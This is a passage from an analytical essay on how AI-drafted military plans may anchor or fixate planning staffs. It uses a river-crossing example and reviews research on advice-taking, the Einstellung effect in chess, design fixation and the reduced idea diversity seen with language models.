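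Suppose a brigade's logistics officer estimates that moving the floating bridge to the downstream site will take six hours. The model's draft lists ten hours, and the officer settles on seven and a half. The weight of advice is (7.5 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.375. A value below 0 means moving away from the advice, and a value above 1 means overshooting it. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an earlier review indicating that both are rare, perhaps under 5% of cases.

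*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

These averages can hide very different behavior. If four officers in ten adopt the model's figure outright and six ignore it, the average weight on the advice is 0.4, although nobody moved 40% of the way toward it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 100,000 judgments from 49 studies, separating people who declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined more often than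 they compromised.

The measure also needs a first estimate. A staff that asks the model before writing anything down doesn't have one, so nobody can calculate how far the staff's judgment moved. The War College team may have been in that position.

### What would it mean to adjust away from a plan?

A staff can adjust a number up or down, but it can adjust only some parts of a plan that way. A plan for the river has a start time, a number of companies for each task, an artillery schedule, a crossing site and an idea of which action will decide the battle. The staff can move the start time from 0200 to 0400, but it can't move the crossing site by degrees, because the bridge and the low banks are six kilometers apart with no place to cross between them.

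A plan halfway between COA 1 and COA 2 would have four or five companies attacking at each site, too few to meet the three-to-one minimum at the bridge. It may well be worse than either plan. Small steps in the right direction usually bring an estimate closer to the truth, but a staff can change a plan's lead battalion, timing, smoke and reserve, and feel that it has thoroughly reworked the draft, while still planning to assault the bridge.

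A staff can therefore adjust away from a plan by changing its settings or by replacing it with a different kind of plan. Anchoring in the ordinary sense applies to changing the settings. Failing to think of a different kind of plan is closer to what psychologists call fixation, in which having one solution in mind blocks the search for others.

Experiments with anchors that aren't numbers give mixed support for extending anchoring to plans. Plous describes one by Quattrone and colleagues in which people read a randomly assigned essay for or against the SALT II arms control treaty, and their opinions shifted toward the essay's position. But the essay's arguments could have changed their minds without any anchoring. Plous also gives a better example, in which jurors who considered the possible verdicts from harshest to most lenient reached harsher verdicts than jurors who started with the most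 lenient. Only the order differed, much as when a staff discusses the model's COA first. However, verdicts can be ranked by severity, and the jurors had the whole list in front of them, unlike a staff with only one draft.

However, Bahník cites work by Mochon and Frederick in which comparing the target with another object, with no number given, did not shift people's estimates. Mochon and Frederick took this to mean that an anchor has to be numerical. Their finding concerns estimates of quantities, so it doesn't rule out that a draft affects the kind of plan a staff chooses. But it is a reason not to assume such an effect just because a number from a wheel of fortune can shift guesses about the United Nations.

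### The numbers inside the plan

Anchoring on numbers alone may be enough to distort planning, because plans contain many numbers that staffs have to estimate. A draft typically includes how long a crossing will take, how many companies each side will have at the decisive point and how many casualties to expect. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on anchoring in these figures. But people estimate them from incomplete information, as they do house prices and prison sentences, so anchoring probably affects them too.

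Whether an anchored estimate changes the decision depends on how close the options are. Suppose the staff would expect 150 casualties at the bridge and 90 downstream without seeing a draft, and a figure in the draft pulls its estimate for the bridge halfway toward that figure. The draft would have to claim fewer than 30 casualties at the bridge for the staff to expect fewer there than downstream. An experienced officer would probably dismiss that figure, although Plous reports that even asking whether San Francisco's average temperature is above or below 558 degrees shifted estimates as much as a plausible anchor did. If the staff's original estimates differed by ten casualties, a draft figure a little more than 20 too low would be enough. COA 2 wins narrowly in the staff's unweighted decision matrix, but it would lose narrowly if it lost on casualties.

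Force ratios can do more harm because they determine which COAs the staff develops. If the draft counts one enemy company at the bridge when the intelligence officer would have counted two, the assault looks easy because it seems to need three companies instead of six.

Tversky and Kahneman also argued that anchoring makes people too optimistic about plans with many steps. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red than on a single draw from a bag that is half red, even though the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. They start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough. A river crossing that needs seven independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, also succeeds slightly less than half the time. A polished AI draft in which every step looks likely can lead planners to make the same mistake, but so can a polished plan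 from a human.

### Other biases that look like anchoring

Suppose an engineer officer would normally estimate seven hours to build a floating bridge, but says five after seeing a model's draft that allows four. This shift toward the draft's number is anchoring, and it would also have happened if the number had come from a corporal or a roll of the dice.

The officer shows automation bias if they copy down four hours because the planning software calculated it, but would have checked a lieutenant's figure against the bridging tables. Judging by the War College game, anchoring and automation bias can occur together.

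Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for, and believing, evidence that fits what you already think. An intelligence officer convinced that the enemy will leave a bridge standing might take a report of engineers working under it as a sign of repairs, when they could be laying explosives. A draft plan can supply the initial belief, but the bias can also occur without one.

A framing effect occurs when people decide differently because the same facts are worded differently. A commander might approve an assault if told that 750 of the 900 attackers will come through unhurt, but hesitate if told that 150 will be killed or wounded.

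Military writing often fails to distinguish these. *Human Biases and Errors*, an issue brief by the Indian colonel Kodilkar, gives the German high command in 1944 as a famous case of anchoring. The Germans expected the Allied invasion at the Pas-de-Calais and did not reorient their forces toward Normandy despite intelligence pointing there. But Kodilkar also explains that the Allied deception plan worked by reinforcing what the Germans already believed, which sounds at least as much like confirmation bias. The deception also gave them false evidence, and being misled by convincing false evidence isn't necessarily a bias.

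Another rival explanation is that people avoid the effort of making corrections. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people with favorable attitudes toward AI were worse at catching errors. A military staff that moves the crossing downstream has to redo the timetable, the artillery plan and the supply plan, while keeping the draft's crossing site requires no extra work. Officers could stay close to a draft just to avoid that work, even if the draft hadn't changed their judgment of where to cross.

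### When moving toward the draft is right

The strongest objection to worrying about anchoring on AI drafts is that people should move toward good advice. Unlike a random number from a wheel of fortune, a draft from a model given the orders, the enemy estimate and the doctrine may merit serious consideration. Planners are biased only to the extent that they give the draft more weight than it deserves.

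For numbers, we can calculate how much that is. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best final answer is their average, which means a weight of advice of 50%. More generally, if neither source is systematically too high or too low, the best weight of advice is the square of the recipient's typical error divided by the sum of both squared errors. If an officer's estimates are typically off by two hours and a model's by one, the officer should move 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of the way to the model's estimate. If the errors are reversed, the officer should move 20% of the way.

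By the 50% standard, Bailey and colleagues' participants used advice too little, whereas people in the anchoring experiments were swayed too easily. Both results may have the same cause, which is that people stay too close to whichever number comes first. In the advice studies, participants had already committed to a number of their own before they saw the advice. A staff that writes its own plan before consulting a model could likewise cling to that plan even if the model's is better.

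The more worrying result for a staff is that the weight people gave advice changed little with how good it seemed, from 32% for advisers who sounded poor to 48% for those who sounded good. An officer who moves about 40% of the way toward any advice, whatever its source, will trust an excellent model too little and a bad one too much. A test would reveal this only if it gave staffs both good and bad drafts.

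The estate agents' case falls between those of the wheel and a good adviser. A listing price is evidence of what a house is worth, since somebody chose it for a reason, so a moderate pull toward it might be sensible. The agents' failure to mention the price makes it less likely that they weighed it deliberately, but an unconscious pull can still be the right size.

The 50% benchmark also assumes that the staff and the model err independently, which they don't when the model works from the staff's own mission analysis. If the intelligence section has wrongly marked the low banks downstream as a swamp, the officers and the model will both avoid them, and their agreement on the bridge will be much weaker evidence than it looks.

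The objection is somewhat weaker for the choice between plans. An overloaded crew would be foolish to ignore a tool as good as the best one in the Air Force's trial. But a workable assault at the bridge may still result in 60 more casualties than a crossing downstream. The quality of the draft is a good reason to wargame it, but it justifies skipping the alternative only if the staff have reason to think that the draft is better than what they would otherwise find, or that they have no time to wargame another COA.

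## Why do people who have seen one solution miss others?

A staff can revise a draft for hours without thinking of a different kind of plan. Psychologists have studied this sort of fixation since at least 1942, when Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars.

*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a version of Luchins's water-jar experiment. In one puzzle, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Luchins first gave people five puzzles that all had this solution, B − A − 2C. He then gave them puzzles with two solutions. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the old rule still works (49 − 23 − 6), but it is quicker to fill A and pour off C once (23 − 3). Finally,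 with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the old rule gives 42, and only A − C works.

When people know one method for solving a problem, it comes to mind and keeps them from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes an experiment in which people practiced one rule on five puzzles. On a later puzzle where both that rule and a shorter method worked, more than 80% of them missed the shorter method. When only the shorter method worked, 64% of them failed to solve the puzzle, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the practice.

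Missing the shortcut is understandable, because the old rule gave the right answer and nothing prompted people to look further. Nothing prompts a staff to look further either when its draft passes all five screening tests. The failures on the last puzzle are more worrying, because people could see that their rule didn't work.

### Chess players who thought they were looking

Solving five puzzles hardly makes someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues turned to chess, where ratings measure players' skill quite precisely. They showed strong players a position with two ways to win. One was smothered mate, a five-move trick that young players learn early, in which you sacrifice your queen to lure an enemy piece onto the square its king needs to escape. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. The players had unlimited time and knew that they had to find the shortest win.

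Players who missed the three-move win then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second position. The table shows how many in each group found the three-move win.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Smothered mate available | Smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
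| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Every expert could find the three-move win once smothered mate was impossible. While it was possible, experts below Grand Master did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who didn't have the distraction. A player that much weaker has almost no chance of winning a real game against them. Each group had only six to eleven players, but a second experiment with other positions showed a gap of about the same size.

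The effect also surprised other experts. Twelve strong players who had seen both solutions predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but none did. An officer who already knows about the low banks downstream may likewise underestimate how easily the rest of the staff could miss them.

All the players noticed smothered mate first, and all said they then looked for something shorter. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a follow-up that tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Players with both solutions available kept looking at the squares that mattered for smothered mate, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. They spent little time on the squares needed for the shorter win, and none of them found it. Players who saw the position without smothered mate divided their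 attention evenly at first, then shifted it to the squares needed for the shorter win shortly before answering. All of them solved it.

Removing the first solution didn't fully free people from its influence either. Experts who had already failed on the original position took 78 seconds to solve the version without smothered mate, even though they had just studied almost the same board, while experts who were new to the position took 37 seconds.

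Officers who say they looked for alternatives to a model's draft may be sincere and still have spent the time studying the bridge. This resembles selective accessibility, the theory that considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, but the evidence for fixation is more direct because it shows where people were looking.

### How far skill helps

Better players were less prone to the effect. The Grand Masters also noticed smothered mate first, but they found the shorter win about seven seconds later. The players who failed searched for eight or nine seconds, so the Grand Masters didn't succeed by trying harder. Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players knew the less familiar pattern well enough for it to come to mind in that time. If so, the pattern recognition that makes experts fast can also help the best of them get past a mediocre first idea.

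How much skill a player needs to find the best move depends on the position. In the second experiment, players had five minutes to find it in each of five positions. In the four harder positions, International Masters and Grand Masters found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. In the easiest position, all of them found it.

The third experiment is closest to military planning, because the players had to choose a plan instead of finding a forced win. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw three positions in a row. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, and the specialists knew that this made the plan fail. In the third, the bishop was still on the bad square, but other changes, mainly to a knight's position, made the plan the best choice again. Four of the five Grand Masters saw this, and the other eight players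 missed it. Most of those eight mentioned the right plan but dismissed it.

A staff could make the same mistake about the downstream site. Suppose it rejects the site in the morning because the only floating bridge has broken down, and the engineers repair the bridge by noon. The staff may not reconsider the site, having already dismissed it.

People seem to escape a bad first idea more easily than a good one. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 expert and 17 novice chess players. In one problem, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three other problems, the familiar-looking move was a blunder, and all the experts and most novices avoided it. However, there was only one problem of the first kind, and everyone saw it first, so some players may have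 been more careful in the other three.

If this result carries over to plans, better models could cause more fixation. A staff will quickly throw out a draft that sends tanks over a river with no bridge, but it may not look far beyond a decent plan for an assault at the bridge. Fixation does less harm in that case, because the staff still has a decent plan. However, a bad plan can be harder to spot than a chess blunder, as the War College team found.

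### Copying a leaky straw

Experiments on designers resemble AI-assisted planning more closely than chess does. The researchers give the designers a first solution, much as a model gives planners a draft, whereas chess players recall their first idea from memory.

In the best-known experiments on this question, which Smith describes in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, Jansson and Smith (1991) asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a cheap spill-proof coffee cup. Half the students first saw a sample design. The two groups produced the same number of designs, but those who had seen the sample were far more likely to use its features.

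Students who saw a sample design also copied its faults. The sample measuring cup lacked a necessary way to deal with overflow, and students who saw it tended to leave one out of their own designs. The sample coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw. The instructions pointed out these faults and told students not to use straws or mouthpieces, but students who had seen the sample kept drawing them. A final experiment found the same kind of copying among professional engineers.

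In a related experiment from 1993, Smith and two colleagues asked people to invent creatures for an Earth-like planet. Some first saw three examples, which differed from each other but all had four legs, two antennae and a tail. These people were much more likely than the others to give their creatures the same features, even when asked to make them as different from the examples as possible.

Smith explains this through memory. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, and therefore makes competing memories harder to recall. Each time a designer thinks of the straw, it becomes more likely to come to mind again. Trying not to think of it doesn't help much, because the recall is involuntary.

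The evidence on warnings is mixed, however. Luchins roughly halved the Einstellung effect in some groups by telling people "don't be blind". In 2005, Chrysikou and Weisberg stopped people from copying faults by telling them to avoid the faults, though pointing them out wasn't enough. A staff that notices an error in a draft should therefore probably write down that the new plan must not contain it.

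Copying also depends on who sees the example. Early attempts to repeat Jansson and Smith's results mostly failed. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that Purcell and colleagues, using the same design problems, found fixation only when the example relied on principles from the designer's own field. Staff officers may therefore be more likely to copy a draft written in the language of Army doctrine than one that looks unfamiliar.

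Examples can also help. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories and borrowed more from the examples, but their ideas were more novel on the whole. The more people copied, the better their solutions tended to be. The benefits were greatest when people saw a single, uncommon example, perhaps because it led them to search deeply in a part of the problem they wouldn't otherwise have explored.

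The link between copying and quality is more useful to a staff that wants one well-developed plan than to one that wants several different plans to compare. It presumably also depends on the examples being good, so it doesn't justify copying a flawed one. A model asked for a plan with no further guidance will probably offer a fairly common one, which is the less useful kind of example. A staff might get more from thinking of the obvious plans itself and then asking the model for an unusual one.

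### What the river staff would probably copy

There doesn't seem to be an experiment on which parts of a military plan people copy. My best guess from the design studies is that they copy the main effort, the axis and the phasing.

The main effort is the action that gets priority for troops and support, the axis is the route the force advances along, and phasing is the order of the operation's stages.

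Suppose the model's draft is an assault at the bridge. The table compares a second COA from a fixated staff with the downstream crossing.

| Feature | Model's draft | Fixated staff's second COA | Downstream crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effort | Six companies storm the bridge | Six companies storm the bridge | Six companies cross by boat and floating bridge |
| Axis | The highway | The highway | The low banks, then upriver to the bridge |
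| Phasing | Shell the far bank, assault, let the division through | Shell the far bank, assault, let the division through | Start a diversion, cross at night, attack from behind |
| Lead battalion | First | Second | Third |
| Start time | 0400 | 0200 | 2200 |

The fixated staff has changed only the lead battalion and the start time. The top three rows are harder to change because the rest of the plan depends on them. Officers also learn them as standard parts of describing an operation, so if Purcell's finding applies, officers will readily adopt them.

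Asking the model for three COAs at once may not solve this. If all three cross the bridge, they are like the three creatures with four legs and a tail, and the staff may copy what the COAs have in common.

Omissions could be worse than errors, because officers have nothing on the page to disagree with. A draft that never mentions what happens if the enemy blows the bridge has the same kind of flaw as the measuring cup with no way to handle overflow. Officers might carefully correct everything in the draft and still end up with a plan that has the same gap.

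### Would a group do better?

Most of these experiments tested people working alone on short tasks. In the first experiment, the chess players who failed spent about ten seconds looking for a better move, while the river staff has three hours to develop COAs. The staff also has to produce a second COA, and an intelligence officer will attack each one in the wargame. But the chess players who failed had also been told to find something better.

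The jar puzzles and chess problems also had known best answers, so the researchers could tell exactly what people had missed. A river crossing has no known best answer, so when a staff settles on the bridge, nobody can be sure whether it overlooked a better plan or chose the best one.

The chess experts all found the shorter win once smothered mate was impossible. A commander might get a similar effect by asking for a course of action that assumes the enemy has already destroyed the bridge. This wouldn't always work, because most of Luchins's trained solvers stayed stuck even after their rule had failed.

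A staff is also a group, and groups solve more puzzles than individuals. In *Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems*, Christine Smith, Bushouse and Lord (2009) gave word puzzles to 24 individuals and 34 groups of three. In one puzzle, "you just me" stands for "just between you and me". Half of the 16 difficult puzzles came with helpful clues and half with misleading ones, such as "beside". After 15 minutes of other work, everyone tried the puzzles again without the clues.

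| Average number solved, out of 8 | Individuals, first try | Individuals, second try | Groups, first try | Groups, second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful clue | 1.50 | 1.71 | 3.62 | 4.24 |
| Misleading clue | 1.21 | 2.37 | 1.91 | 3.76 |

Groups lost much of their advantage over individuals when clues were misleading. On the first try, they solved 2.4 times as many puzzles as individuals with helpful clues, but only 1.6 times as many with misleading ones. Groups also remembered more of the misleading clues afterward, about six out of eight, compared with three and a half for individuals. The researchers had expected this to make it harder for groups to recover, but groups improved at least as much as individuals after the break.

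Because a planning staff has several people, it matters whether they start generating ideas together or separately. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) summarizes experiments by Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith in which students suggested improvements to their university. Students who worked alone and pooled their lists afterward had more ideas, in more categories, than students who could read each other's ideas in a chat window. In a second experiment, each student's chat partner secretly worked for the researchers and supplied between one and twenty typical ideas. Students who saw many of these ideas explored fewer categories than students who saw few, but had about as many ideas overall.

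Students who had seen typical ideas in the first half of the session and then spent five minutes on something else produced 86% more ideas in the second half than those who carried on without a break, and explored 57% more categories. The students were suggesting improvements to a university, which is very different from planning an attack, but even a staff with only 40 minutes to develop COAs can spare five minutes.

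Longer team projects suggest that discussion can strengthen an early bias. Laakso, Björklund and Kirjavainen (2016), in *Collaborative Fixation in Early Problem Exploration and Ideation Workshops*, followed interdisciplinary student teams working on complex design projects. When one perspective dominated a team's initial view of the problem, it dominated even more after a workshop, while teams that started out balanced stayed more balanced. If every officer has read the same draft before the first meeting, one perspective may already dominate, and discussion may strengthen it. Having the engineer, the intelligence officer and the operations officer each sketch a crossing beforehand would make a balanced start more likely.

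## Do AI-written drafts narrow what people come up with?

The students who copied the leaky straw had seen a sample that a researcher chose. More recent experiments instead show people ideas from a language model or an image generator. Some test whether each person's work gets better, and others test whether different people's work becomes more alike. A few test for fixation, which means that each person explores fewer directions.

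AI-written drafts can make plans more alike across staffs (collective narrowing) or reduce the range of options a single staff considers (individual narrowing), and either can happen without the other. Suppose ten brigades face similar rivers, and each asks the same model for help. The model gives every staff the same three COAs: storm the bridge, cross downstream, or land troops behind the enemy by helicopter. The ten plans will probably be more alike than they would have been without the model, but a staff that would only have thought of the bridge has now considered two other options as well. If the model instead gives a staff three versions of the bridge assault and the staff looks no further, the narrowing is individual.

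### Better ideas, but more alike

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4. Each product had to appeal to college students and cost no more than $50. The students had come up with their ideas in a 2021 course, before chatbots were common. College-age Americans then said how likely they would be to buy each product.

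The average was 40% for the students' ideas and 46% for GPT-4's, or 49% when the researchers first gave GPT-4 six successful ideas from earlier classes. Of the 40 ideas that people most wanted to buy, 35 came from GPT-4. Rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style made no significant difference, so better sales copy doesn't explain these results.

GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students'. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for the students, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity.

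This study compared 50 students with one model, and none of the students worked from an AI draft. It indicates what a model is likely to show people, but not what they do with it. It also suggests that missing some of the human ideas may do little harm, because people were less interested in buying a student's idea the further it was from GPT-4's nearest one.

### How to measure whether ideas differ

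These similarity scores come from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that software assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. You multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. (A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.)

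Three of the product ideas were an adjustable book holder, a laptop riser and a strap for attaching a water bottle to a backpack. The real lists had 512 numbers each, but suppose they had only two:

- Book holder: (3, 4)
- Laptop riser: (4, 3)
- Bottle strap: (4, −3)

Each list has a length of 5. The book holder and the laptop riser have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. The book holder and the strap have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25, or 0, and the riser and the strap have one of (16 − 9) / 25, or 0.28. The average similarity is 0.41. Terwiesch and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a diversity score, here 0.59. Other researchers compare each idea with the average embedding of the group.

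Embedding similarity also depends on wording. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of two people who both suggested eating more fruit, but whose suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were phrased differently. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both proposed by a model, scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned features such as sensors and an app.

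Differences in wording probably account for only a small part of the measured gap between people and models. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained.

The problem could be worse for military plans. Two COAs in the Army's standard format might be identical except that one says "at the bridge" and the other "at the low banks". An embedding-based measure would probably score them as near-duplicates, even though the commander cares most about that difference. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites work by Jain and others arguing that diversity should depend on what the task is for.

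Deng and colleagues do something like this. They sort each product by its field, the need it meets and its physical form, and count how many of the three differ between two ideas. A staff could compare COAs the same way, using the main effort, the axis and the phasing. The fixated staff's second COA matches the model's draft on all three, while the downstream crossing differs on all three.

### When people see the AI's ideas

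People's work also becomes more alike when they see AI ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone. Another group saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing each of their own. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then, for each metaphor, saw five GPT-4o explanations of why it fit.

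The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the rest of its group's, so higher numbers mean less variety.

| Writers | Worked alone | Saw AI metaphors | Saw AI explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Seeing AI metaphors made the writers' own metaphors more alike. Seeing only AI explanations did not significantly affect their metaphors, but their own explanations became more alike in style. Independent raters scored writers who saw AI metaphors three to four points higher out of 100 for aptness and clarity. Native speakers also gained about five points for novelty and surprise, but non-native speakers gained almost nothing on those measures.

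The 101st Airborne brigade worked much like the group that saw only explanations. Its officers supplied the concept, and the AI wrote it up. If the result holds for staffs that work this way, their concepts would still differ, but their orders would begin to sound the same.

On a small task, people using AI can come up with very similar ideas. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalyzed experiments in which each participant submitted one idea. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine of these people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle" (Axios, *Study*, 2025). Penn Today reports that every idea from people working without AI was unique.

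Doshi and Hauser found the same pattern in short stories in 2024. AI help made individual stories more creative but also more like each other, according to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on AI's psychological effects.

On average, AI narrows creative output less than the toy example suggests. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at a third of a standard deviation. An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found an effect more than twice as large, but it used only six results from 1,017 people, so the newer figure is probably more reliable.

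The narrowing effect was strongest when the task had constraints. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of improving public transportation, as opposed to listing uses for a paperclip. Planning a river crossing also involves constraints, so it is much more like the transportation task.

A loss of variety across a group matters to an army when many headquarters use the same model, which the Pentagon's shared platforms make likely. But it doesn't show that any one staff has stopped looking for alternatives. When each person submits only one toy or story, researchers can't tell how many directions that person considered.

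### Does each person explore less?

Two experiments with language models measured how varied ideas were within each person's set and across the group. Neither found that seeing a model's ideas made an individual's own ideas less varied.

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) analyzed 33 people who brainstormed with ChatGPT and, separately, with a deck of cards bearing cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". They had eight minutes for each task, such as making a stuffed animal more fun to play with. With ChatGPT, their ideas were about half a standard deviation closer to the group's average than with the cards. But each person's own ideas varied about as much as with the cards, and they fell into 27% more categories.

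Anderson and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT made people's ideas more alike by giving them similar suggestions, and that it did not cause fixation. That is plausible, but 33 participants are too few to rule out a modest fixation effect. The study also compared ChatGPT with another aid rather than with unaided work. About two-thirds of the participants entered their own ideas before using ChatGPT, which may have protected them from fixation.

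The larger experiment also found that people resisted the AI's ideas. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) gave 460 people two minutes at a time to think of unusual uses for objects such as a tire. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, others saw seven strategies for coming up with ideas, and the rest got no help. After three rounds and a short break, everyone did another round without AI.

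Seeing the AI's ideas did not make a person's own ideas significantly more similar to one another. People didn't seem to use the AI's ideas much, let alone fixate on them, even though those ideas scored nearly half a point higher for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ones people submitted.

The strategies did narrow people's ideas, and the effect continued after the AI was gone. In the final round, people who had seen strategies also had less original ideas than those who had never had help. This is a little worrying for a staff, because officers who reject a model's plan may still adopt its approach to the problem.

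An experiment with pictures found stronger evidence of fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024), people saw an example avatar, then had 20 minutes to sketch as many different avatars for a chatbot as they could. Some could use the image generator Midjourney, some could use Google's image search, and some had no aid. According to *Inkspire* (2025), people with the image generator were more fixated and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than the others.

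Raters scored fixation by counting how many features of the example turned up in each person's sketches. The researchers supplied the example, so the score mainly shows that people with Midjourney had more trouble getting away from an idea they had already seen. Perhaps they described the example to Midjourney and got polished versions of it. A staff could do the same by pasting the division's rough concept into a prompt. People also copied parts of the AI's images, according to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*.

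One possible reason that pictures caused fixation and lists of one-line ideas did not is that a picture looks finished, while a list shows that there are several possibilities and leaves the details open. A drafted COA, with a sketch and a task for every unit, is more like the picture. If that is right, a single detailed draft is riskier than a list of seven rough concepts, but neither Anderson and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues tested a single detailed draft.

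AI text can also change what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey.

This is closer to anchoring than to fixation, although the assistant's arguments may simply have persuaded people. An officer who spends an hour polishing a draft that calls the bridge decisive might come to believe it and still be able to name three other places to cross.

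### Getting the variety back

Asking a model for product ideas in separate chats made the ideas less diverse. Asking for a COA in three separate chats may therefore not give planners more varied options, even though the first answer can't influence the others. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways of getting 100 ideas from GPT-4o and compared the ideas' diversity scores with the students'.

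| Source of the ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, with a different persona for each batch | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had picked | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, drafting short ideas and revising them to differ | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request for a long list | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.58 |
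| GPT-4o, one idea from each separate chat | 0.45 |

Separate AI chats tend to start with similar ideas. Deng and colleagues collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions. Within a session, GPT-4o moved into new categories about as fast as a person did. But the first ideas from ten people covered 14 categories on average, compared with fewer than nine for ten GPT-4o sessions.

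With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was about four. Every product falls into three categories (a field, a need and a form), so the ten sessions started with almost the same kind of product. Better models may therefore make separate chats even less useful as a source of alternatives.

Deng and colleagues got the most variety by combining two methods. In each session, they gave the model the persona of an ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They also told it to write short titles, revise them to be more different, and only then describe the products. The 83 sessions produced 240 different combinations of field, need and form, compared with 196 from 83 people and 85 from the model without these methods. People's ideas did not become more varied when they followed the same revision procedure. A staff may therefore gain more variety from telling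 a model to move away from its first idea than from telling its own officers to do so.

Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the responses had the same supposedly new features, particularly scents. Constraints worked better, such as telling GPT-4o that the product had to fold flat to fit in an envelope. Asking for a plan that assumes a bridge is gone may therefore help a model, as well as a staff, vary its ideas.

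Using several companies' models is a less certain remedy. When Terwiesch and colleagues mixed ideas from four models, the mixture was about as diverse as the students' ideas, but the best single model did nearly as well on its own (0.756, compared with 0.763 for the mixture). *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers still converged, mostly on digital products, even when prompts made their individual ideas more novel. Dolan describes an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots gave answers more alike than those of 102 people.

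These methods all vary what the model writes, which helps only if people consider it. *Partnering with Generative AI*, a 2025 paper, tested people's reactions more directly and reports that their ideas became more diverse after they worked with an AI that asked them questions. An AI that made suggestions narrowed people's ideas for using everyday objects but not their ideas for new products, perhaps because inventing a product first required finding a real need. The 101st Airborne's executive officer used AI in the questioning role.

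### What is different about a staff

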